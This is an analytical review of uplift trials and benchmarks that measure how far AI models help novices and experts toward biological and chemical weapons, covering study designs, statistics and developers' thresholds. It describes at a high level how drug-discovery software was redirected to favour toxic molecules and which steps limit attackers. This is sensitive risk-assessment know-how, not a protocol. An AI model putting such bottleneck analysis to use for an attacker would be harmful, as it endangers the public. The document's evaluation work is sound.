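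This means the trial probably underestimates what people could get from the same models with more practice. Software that lets a model carry out a whole task also gives the user fewer chances to make mistakes. An uplift trial is therefore a poor guide to the most a model could help someone, even if it accurately measures how much the model helped its participants.

On many of these questions, the participants would have done better to copy the advice without judging it, which also weakens the common reassurance that expert advice is useless to someone who can't judge it. But copying works well in a test because somebody else has chosen the question and a wrong answer has no consequences. In a real project, the user has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and decide what to try next.

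There is tentative evidence that models help people correct errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access raised the share of responses showing the correction of a major error by 37 percentage points, although the interval runs from 6 to 67. If the estimate is right, the models supplied some of the error correction that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked, but participants hardly noticed it. They valued explanations and information more, and only 12% of their ratings named error detection as the most useful form of help.

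### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run its own trials since before Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, describes the Claude Opus 4 trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study concerned a much older model.

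A trial with nine people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. It is likely to miss much smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in these trials as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company's report on the model's tests and risks, combines the trials with benchmarks and the opinions of outside experts.

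Anthropic has since moved towards harder tasks. The earlier ratios for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from trials in which people wrote virology protocols. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran one trial on virology protocols and another on what it calls creative biology. Alongside the scores, it now reports the number of critical failures, which are errors serious enough to defeat a protocol. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6.

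Average scores in the same trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio is about 2.5, above the threshold of 2 that Anthropic used for earlier models. But the higher score may reflect the model's own work more than what a person achieved with its help, so the ratio isn't directly comparable with those for earlier models.

Anthropic has become less confident that its newer models fall below its threshold for help with novel weapons. *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, reports that the company judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It again judged that Mythos 5.1, a later model, had not reached the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination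 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that most of this finding rests on the model's shortcomings in exercises with people, such as poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice.

### Why a better plan may still fail

All of these results depend on how graders scored written work. RAND's experts gave an overall judgement, which can consider how the parts of a plan fit together but may vary between experts. OpenAI and Anthropic used rubrics, which are more consistent but can reward a plan merely for mentioning the right things. OpenAI tried to limit this by withholding marks for advanced steps from participants who missed a basic one.

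The length of answers also complicates grading. OpenAI found that completeness also rose with GPT-4, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, but suspected that this was partly because models write down every detail while people leave out things they know. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were longer and contained more step-by-step lists. Graders who have read enough of these answers can probably guess which ones had help, which makes it harder to keep them blind.

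A plan can also score well and still not work. Suppose critical failures occur randomly and independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. About 0.14% of protocols will have no critical failures if the average is 6.6, and about 1.4% will have none if it is 4.3. Reducing the average by about a third therefore makes a protocol with no critical failures about ten times as likely, but almost every protocol still fails. Real errors aren't independent, and an average doesn't show how the most capable participants performed, so developers should publish the whole distribution.

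People with AI may also fail to realise that a plan is bad. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI improved participants' judgement of their own answers, but those who said they were 100% confident were still right only about 45% of the time with AI, compared with about 35% without it.

Planning may never have been the main obstacle. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information its participants found without AI, and concluded that a lack of access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. But an attacker with a hopeless plan will waste his laboratory skill, so better planning could still matter to someone who already has that skill. Laboratory trials can test whether better planning matters to a novice.

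### Open-weight models as the baseline

All the trials so far compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. This baseline is sensible for measuring AI's total effect, but less useful to a company deciding whether to release another open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents such a model and describes its performance as competitive with larger models like GLM-5.2. An attacker who could download Beam could also download one of its rivals, so the additional risk from releasing Beam depends on whether it would help an attacker more than they would.

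The measured benefit of a model depends on the baseline. If 10% of people could produce a workable plan with the internet, 25% with an existing open-weight model and 27% with a new one, a trial against the internet would correctly show a gain of 17 percentage points, and a trial against the existing model would correctly show a gain of two. The smaller figure supports releasing the new model, since withholding it would prevent little harm, but it does not show that the new model is safe. A small trial also could not distinguish a two-point gain from zero.

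Using an existing model as the baseline also brings back the "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups would avoid it: one with the internet, one with the best existing open-weight model and one with the new model. It would cost more than a two-group trial but would show both the overall gain and how much of it came from the new model.

Reflection reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. But users can modify their copies, so a useful trial would compare both open-weight models with their refusals removed. If only the older model had lost its refusals, the new one could look harmless just because it refused to help.

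### Developers as examiners

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. It chooses the task, the participants, the time limit and the threshold for concern, and a finding of serious uplift can delay a product or make it more expensive to run. Even if nobody falsifies anything, defensible choices such as a short time limit or a strict definition of success can make a reassuring result more likely.

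Companies have mixed incentives, because they may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models or for caution. The published results don't seem to play down the risks, either. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might help experts even though its results were not statistically significant, and Anthropic took on the burden of stronger safeguards after its trials of Claude Opus 4. But the companies chose which results to publish, and outsiders can't know what a different trial design would have found.

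Both companies hired outside graders, which helps with the marking but not with the choice of task or threshold. The pool of suitable graders is also small. Gryphon Scientific wrote and marked OpenAI's tasks, and two of the eight experts who judged RAND's plans were also affiliated with Gryphon. As another protection, Zhang and colleagues withheld the results and the answers to the non-public questions from the data collectors until they had finished.

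Anthropic's reliance on exercises with people makes its results harder to check, because outsiders cannot easily repeat a trial that needs vetted volunteers, a model without safeguards and a secret marking scheme. The company could publish each participant's score and number of critical failures without revealing anything about the protocols. With groups this small, that would be only a few dozen numbers, and readers could see whether a ratio just under a threshold reflected the whole group or one unusually good or bad participant.

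## Trials with novices in a biology laboratory

In laboratory trials, researchers give beginners a bench, equipment and a goal, and compare those who have AI with those who don't. These trials come closer to showing whether someone could carry out a plan, which trials of written plans can't show. They are rare because they take a long time to organise and because the tasks have to resemble dangerous work without being dangerous. Researchers have published only one sizeable trial so far.

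### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week randomised controlled trial with 153 novices. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after California had enacted its law on frontier developers. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, so many already knew some science.

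The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Every participant had four hours of training in using chatbots, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids, producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the "core" sequence, which stands in for reverse genetics, or making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials throughout. The virus causes no disease and cannot replicate by itself, and the tasks were not hazardous even in combination.

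Participants received an objective for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. They later lowered the threshold for success in virus production and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have known which group the changes would favour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, it had no authority over the design.

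### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both rates were far below what specialists had forecast. A one-sided test for whether AI helped gave P = 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The gap was small enough that two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

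| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the difference in growing cells came closest to statistical significance (P = 0.059). The researchers tested the last four tasks separately and did not correct for running several tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of the four and the tests were independent, at least one would still give a P-value of 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time.

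Other results make it more likely that AI helped with the cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison deserves less weight than the one that includes all participants, because people who drop out are not a random sample, though 64 people remained in each group.

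Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly, where the AI group lost its lead. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. Either count is less decisive than it sounds, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to lead at most of the steps that follow.

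### The gains a trial of this size would miss

After pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because so few people completed the sequence, the trial had much less statistical power than planned.

If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial with 77 people in each group would have about five successes without AI and ten with it. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance from one trial to the next, would be about 4.8 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test requires an observed gap of about 1.96 times that, or 9.4 points. The true gap would be only 6.6 points, so the trial would detect the doubling only if chance made the observed gap large enough,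 which would happen about 28% of the time.

The one-sided test that the researchers planned requires a smaller gap, about 7.9 percentage points, and would detect a doubling of the success rate about 39% of the time, or somewhat less often with the exact test they finally used. Hong and colleagues give a similar figure, 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group with a two-sided test, or about 250 with a one-sided test.

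The trial's results don't fit the gain of nearly 22 percentage points that the researchers had planned for. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points. But the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio of about 2.15. Active Site says the data suggest "with some confidence" that the models had no large effect. This is right if "large" means many percentage points, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling of a small chance of success.

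### The later estimate of 1.4

Because the planned test had so little to work with, the researchers afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a loose assumption about which effects are likely and updates it with the data. The model also allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and skill between people. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

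This is weaker evidence than the planned test would have provided with enough successes, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results and fitted several models before selecting one. They did select it sensibly, by how well each model predicted data not used to fit it, and the other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

Pooling also lets results from the easy tasks affect the estimate for the hard ones. Measuring liquids and growing cells account for more than three-quarters of all successes, and neither was what stopped most people from completing the core sequence. Participants could choose which tasks to work on, and some tasks became available only after they had completed another, so the results for single tasks partly reflect those choices.

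The figure of 1.4 is the estimated gain on one task, not in making a virus. For the core sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is a reasonable best guess, but a new trial would have to confirm it.

### Where the AI users went wrong

The AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

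DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse, although part of it requires no laboratory skill. Participants first have to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they can do on a computer. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of this task based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

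The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the correct materials. But many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what people used in their final attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | AI users |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
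| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong DNA or the wrong method, and 17 had a workable approach but failed. Among people with a workable approach, 41% succeeded (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which explains part of the failure. The counts alone don't show how many of the 31 followed a model's mistake and how many made their own, perhaps after asking a poor question.

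If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, that would be about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work.

Only about 14 of the 77 AI users produced the virus, a task for which the researchers supplied the DNA. Even if all of them had also completed the other two core tasks, the main result, the completion rate, would have been about 18%. Better advice on DNA assembly could have raised it above that only by freeing time for virus production.

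### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 handle badly written questions better and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they had found. They suggest that future trials could find more uplift. That seems plausible given the benchmark scores, but the reported improvements are in the models' answers, and nobody has yet observed novices acting on those answers.

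A new trial would reveal problems that this comparison can't. The researchers knew which mistakes to look for, but a new participant using a new model may run into errors that nobody has noticed yet. People also ignore good advice or fail to ask for it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial of computer-based tasks, novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. The 17 people who failed despite having a workable approach needed some other kind of help, which a newer model may or may not be able to give.

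Benchmarks from late 2026 also suggest that the newest models give uneven laboratory advice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company preprint unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

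That last finding matters for novices because a beginner is unlikely to know which hint to give. But these were open research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, where following an established procedure would not be enough. The criteria also reward agreement with what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another benchmark, of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Neither benchmark involves a person doing laboratory work.

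As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models or with trained biologists. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, explains some of the reasons in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He doesn't think a trial for every release is feasible. He proposes running one perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmarks seem to show, and testing several models in each. Testing models together would spread the fixed costs, although each additional group would need its own participants to keep the comparisons' statistical power.

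### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico ran a much smaller trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT with the reasoning model o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Their three-day task was to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin.

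*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. The paper gives totals of four people with AI and three without it after a second attempt. The total of three doesn't match the paper's own description of the control group, in which one person succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, for a total of two.

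These numbers are inconclusive, both because there are so few of them and because an expert offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck, so nobody's success was entirely unaided. The researchers' observations of the volunteers are more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT that used video and audio distracted the volunteers, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

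The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their task was too easy, because most people could do it without AI. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The Active Site trial more or less met that standard, and its results show that such a task is a poor test of whether AI makes rare successes somewhat more common, though it is a good test of whether AI makes a nearly impossible task routine. A better suggestion from the pilot is to divide the work into independent segments and let everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the previous one. A trial can then show which stages AI helps with, even if few people would complete the whole task.

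### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons have long argued that the main obstacle is skill, which a chatbot can't pass on. Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentoring and depends on muscle memory and sense memory. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories from the American and Soviet programmes, says people conclude that the weapons are easy to make because the technology has peaceful uses and anyone can buy it. She thinks they pay too little attention to what held the programmes back.

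Others think this barrier can weaken. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says that typing a question and getting an answer that pulls everything together is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

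The Active Site trial doesn't clearly support either position. The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet 55% of the control group grew cells without a teacher, and the AI group had its clearest advantage on this task. The models did badly at choosing pieces of DNA, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill.

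Sceptics can point to the 17 people who had a workable approach and still couldn't assemble the DNA, and to the more than 80% of each group who never produced the virus. The disagreement is partly about what tacit knowledge is. A video can show how to hold a pipette, and YouTube's popularity suggests that participants learned a good deal this way. It's harder to learn from a video why a particular batch of cells died. The article in Hindustan Times calls such diagnosis an essential skill that nobody can pick up from a textbook alone. Models now answer written troubleshooting questions better than most specialists, but a novice may not mention the detail that matters because he hasn't noticed it.

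A third group, with no AI but with a correct protocol written by an expert for that laboratory, could help show whether novices fail because of bad advice or lack of skill. If this group failed about as often as the others, lack of skill would be the main barrier, and better models would change little until they could teach that skill. If most of the group succeeded, lack of information would be the barrier, and the improvements in 2026 models would be more worrying. The reanalysis approximates this comparison by looking at the 29 people with a workable approach, but this group was self-selected.

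In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera bases her argument on the number of steps as well as the skill they require. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, so she thinks help with a few steps would leave the overall chance extremely low. But this calculation allows only one try at each step, whereas participants in the trial had unlimited tries for eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer. On the other hand, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project or release anything. Their virus is also generally considered easier to make than influenza. The 5% to 7% who completed the core tasks therefore did only part of what an attacker would have to do, under easier conditions and with an easier virus.

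### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics accept the trial's result but think it concerns the wrong people. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report on an analysis in the Guardian, says that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. She worries most about organisations and states with experienced scientists and suitable laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a similar point about AI agents, which let experts test and improve far more designs than before.

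Another reason to look beyond novices is that a new model may help people with some training well before it helps beginners. A trial with only novices would then detect the danger late. OpenAI's 2024 trial of written tasks is weak evidence of this, because experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although the experts also had a less restricted model. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how AI affected participants' performance in growing cells, but the participants were all novices, so their experience varied little.

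Novices are worth testing because they greatly outnumber trained people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, whether trained or not. That makes 100 attempts among 100 million untrained people and 0.1 among 100,000 trained ones. If an untrained person's attempt has a 0.01% chance of success and a trained person's has a 10% chance, each group produces 0.01 expected successes, because the untrained group is 1,000 times larger but each of its attempts is 1,000 times less likely to succeed.

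Now suppose that AI raises the novices' chance tenfold, to 0.1%, and doubles the experts' chance, to 20%. The novices then account for 0.1 expected successes and the experts for 0.02. A trial with about 77 people in each group could not detect the novices' gain, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. With other invented numbers the experts would matter more, especially if a trained person's attack would kill more people. Trained people may also be more likely to try. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, for example, had done doctoral studies in virology. Whom to test depends on quantities that nobody knows well, so there is a good case for testing both groups.

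Trials with experts are harder to run. In his essay for METR, Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success in novel research is harder to define than success in an established procedure, and that studies of such work demand more oversight. Experts also differ a lot from one another. One solution is a crossover design, in which each person does one task with AI and another without it, in random order. This compares people with themselves, but the two tasks must be equally hard.

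A trial could also recruit people between the two extremes, such as biology graduates who have worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. More of them would presumably succeed at the same harmless tasks, which would make the results easier to interpret. With 77 people in each group and a two-sided test, a trial has about an 11% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold gain if 6.6% of the control group succeed, and about a 48% chance if 30% succeed.

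## Evidence on chemical weapons

The trials described so far mostly concern biology, and there is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier uplift studies with human participants, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. In the tenth, from 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts on a mixture of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks and found no significant uplift. This result is hard to weigh because Gupta and colleagues list the study as a controlled trial with three groups, but say in the text of the same paper that Anthropic's assessments had no control groups.

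Gupta and colleagues' study is the main public comparison of people planning a chemical attack with and without AI. Nobody appears to have published a trial that makes the same comparison for chemical laboratory work.

### One study of planning

In the chemical part of the study, 137 people planned an attack by a lone actor with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Of these, 45 had the model from the start and 47 had only a search engine. The other 45 planned with a search engine for six hours, then came back for four more hours to revise their plans with the model. Experts rated the science and the practical side of each plan separately, without knowing which plans had involved AI.

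The model produced no measurable gain in the science. It seemed to help with the practical side when people revised an existing plan, and this gain came close to the study's threshold. But no group revised its plans without the model, so the gain could have come partly or wholly from having four extra hours and a second look at the plan.

There is also some doubt about how participants were assigned to groups. The paper's summary table lists the study as a randomised controlled trial, but the description of the method mentions only an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models. With groups of 45 and 92 people, the comparison of plans written from scratch could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and correction for multiple comparisons raises that threshold. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest technical gain.

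Experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Good instruction evidently didn't lead to better science, and the published results don't show why. The search engine may have supplied much the same information, or participants may have used the model badly.

### What models know about chemistry

Knowledge tests are easier to find. Human experts scored 43.3% on the chemistry subset of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice benchmark. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. A model with this much textbook knowledge has therefore been free to download since at least mid-2025.

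The experts' score is surprisingly low for a test with four options, where random guessing gives 25%. If both the experts and Gemini guessed at random whenever they couldn't answer a question, the experts' score of 43.3% means that they could answer about 24% of the questions, and Gemini's 79.4% means that it could answer about 73%. Many of the questions were probably outside the experts' specialties or about obscure facts. In either case, the gap between the scores is not a good measure of who would be more useful in a laboratory.

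Reflection AI used the same subset in November 2026 to assess its open-weight model Beam, and warned that higher accuracy does not by itself show that a model can help develop or use chemical weapons. The test may also understate what a reasoning model can do, because it scores the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it reason first. Reflection had much more evidence on biology, including tests of agents and an uplift trial that compared Beam with a similar open model.

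The UK AI Security Institute's private chemistry questions are a better kind of test because they require open-ended answers. But the institute's most striking result, on troubleshooting, came from its biology questions, so it is not a finding about chemistry.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Professional researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, gave the best-known demonstration of AI's chemical risks, using specialist software rather than a chatbot. The software proposes new molecules and scores them on their predicted properties. The scores guide its search for better candidates, and predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. For a Swiss conference on emerging threats, the researchers made predicted toxicity raise the score instead.

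In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reported that the software generated about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the paper as a wake-up call for the industry. The researchers briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

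Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, notes that the demonstration showed how easily such software can be redirected, not how toxic the particular structures were.

The number of candidates that would be dangerous depends on how accurate the predictions are and how rare extreme toxicity is. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, published an expert group's review, *Artificial Intelligence*. The review cites software with an average balanced accuracy of 87% on nine toxicity tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic chemicals that a model correctly flags and the share of harmless ones that it correctly clears.

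Suppose the software correctly classifies 87% of extremely toxic molecules and 87% of all others, and that one molecule in a thousand is extremely toxic. Among a million molecules, it would correctly flag 870 and wrongly flag about 130,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged molecules would be extremely toxic. If one in ten molecules were extremely toxic, about 43% of those flagged would be. The 2022 search concentrated on promising structures, so its hit rate may have been well above 1%, but this is a guess without tests.

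A correct prediction only describes a molecule. An attacker would still have to work out how to make it, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it and get it to the victims. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, describes the necessary expertise, controlled ingredients and equipment as far beyond the reach of most non-state actors.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that there are already enough chemical warfare agents without AI's help. This seems right about a novice. Someone who can't make a known agent gains nothing from a list of 40,000 unknown ones. It is less convincing about a state with skilled chemists, which might want a substance that inspectors aren't looking for and detectors don't recognise. The OPCW's experts think that there may be thousands of relatives of known agents that are similarly lethal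 and fall outside current controls.

The demonstration has also been used as evidence of the danger of biological weapons, although the molecules were toxic chemicals, which are not infectious. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives rise to bioweapons") put the 40,000 molecules in its headline.

### Where chemistry is easier and where it is harder

In discussing Aum Shinrikyo, Danzig contrasted following a recipe with having a feel for growing bacteria. This suggests that chemistry is an easier route than biology, and the historical record partly supports that. Gupta and colleagues took the following figures from a database of plots by non-state actors, excluding vague plans and cases where someone only meant to threaten.

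| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 387 | 89 |
| Plots in which someone used the agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| Plots with 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

Chemical plotters were about twice as likely as biological plotters to use their weapon. The record is weaker evidence of how severe the attacks are. About 5% of the chemical attacks caused 100 or more casualties. If the same were true of biological attacks, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of 23 attacks caused that many.

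Gupta and colleagues also used these figures to judge the plans in their study. The technical experts gave the average AI-assisted chemical plan an 11% chance of delivering the weapon, far below the historical 55%, and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, well above the historical 3%. The second comparison shows little, because every plan in the study aimed at 100 casualties, which many of the historical plotters presumably did not. The experts' two averages would also mean that practically every successful delivery caused mass casualties, when only about one in twenty did so in the past. The test covered only plans written with AI, so it can't show what the AI added.

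Chemical weapons present their own obstacles. The treaty requires declarations and inspections for listed chemicals, including some precursors (ingredients), and an unusual purchase may attract attention. Because chemicals don't multiply as microbes do, a chemist needs enough starting material for the whole quantity. Mistakes during production can poison the chemist. AI could increase this risk because, according to the review of AI in chemistry, models sometimes make up reactions or give false safety instructions. Such an error might end the plot, but it could also harm people nearby.

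The biggest difference is that chemicals don't spread from person to person. If an attacker infects ten people with a contagious disease and each case leads to two more, 630 people will have caught it after five further rounds. To harm 63 times as many people with a chemical, other things being equal, the attacker must get about 63 times as much of it to them. (Many biological agents aren't contagious either, so this contrast is really with the ones that are.)

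Planning and troubleshooting, the steps where a language model could help most, may be less of an obstacle in chemistry than in biology. If so, AI would probably help a chemical attacker less at those steps, but a larger share of the people it did help might go on to use a weapon. Nobody has measured either effect.

### The OPCW's view

The OPCW's Director-General had been calling for close attention to AI for some time before the review, for instance in OPCW (2025), a note to member states. The group that wrote the review had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. It concluded that AI could help inspectors but could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. According to the review, would-be producers have historically lacked ingredients, equipment and suppliers, as well as practical experience of troubleshooting and scaling up. AI planning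 tools now help with some of the troubleshooting and scaling up.

This is expert judgement based on published research and 26 presentations. The group ran no trial, and most of its statements about misuse concern what AI "can" or "may" do. It cites the 2022 demonstration to illustrate that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemicals. This claim goes slightly beyond the demonstration, because the people who ran it were professionals using their own company's software.

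The group's more original concern is automation. Some commercial laboratories carry out experiments submitted online, and a RAND paper that the group cites identified 15 organisations offering this. Customers never handle the chemicals or buy the equipment, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases may see only part of the activity. How much this helps an attacker depends on how carefully the laboratories check their customers and orders. According to one review that the group discusses, the safety and security concerns are manageable if they are addressed early.

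The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. Its experts recommend that it help governments recognise signs of misuse and keep a list of companies selling chemical planning software, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. They also want it to use AI to look for dangerous molecules and ways round the existing controls before anyone else finds them. Much of the rest of their advice is about the organisation's own work, such as processing declarations and training inspectors.

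### One threshold for two kinds of weapon

AI developers often set a single capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This makes practical sense because the worry in both cases is that a model will guide someone through obtaining materials, producing an agent and releasing it. Gupta and colleagues use one list of steps for both kinds of attack and different lists for radiological and nuclear attacks. The same filters and monitoring can also cover both chemical and biological weapons.

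A shared threshold for biological and chemical weapons works well when a model is found to give serious help with biological weapons, because the developer can then strengthen safeguards for both, even if no one has tested the model on chemistry. But a reassuring result in biology doesn't show that the model is safe in chemistry. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers both fields, while the trials behind its published ratios used virology protocols.

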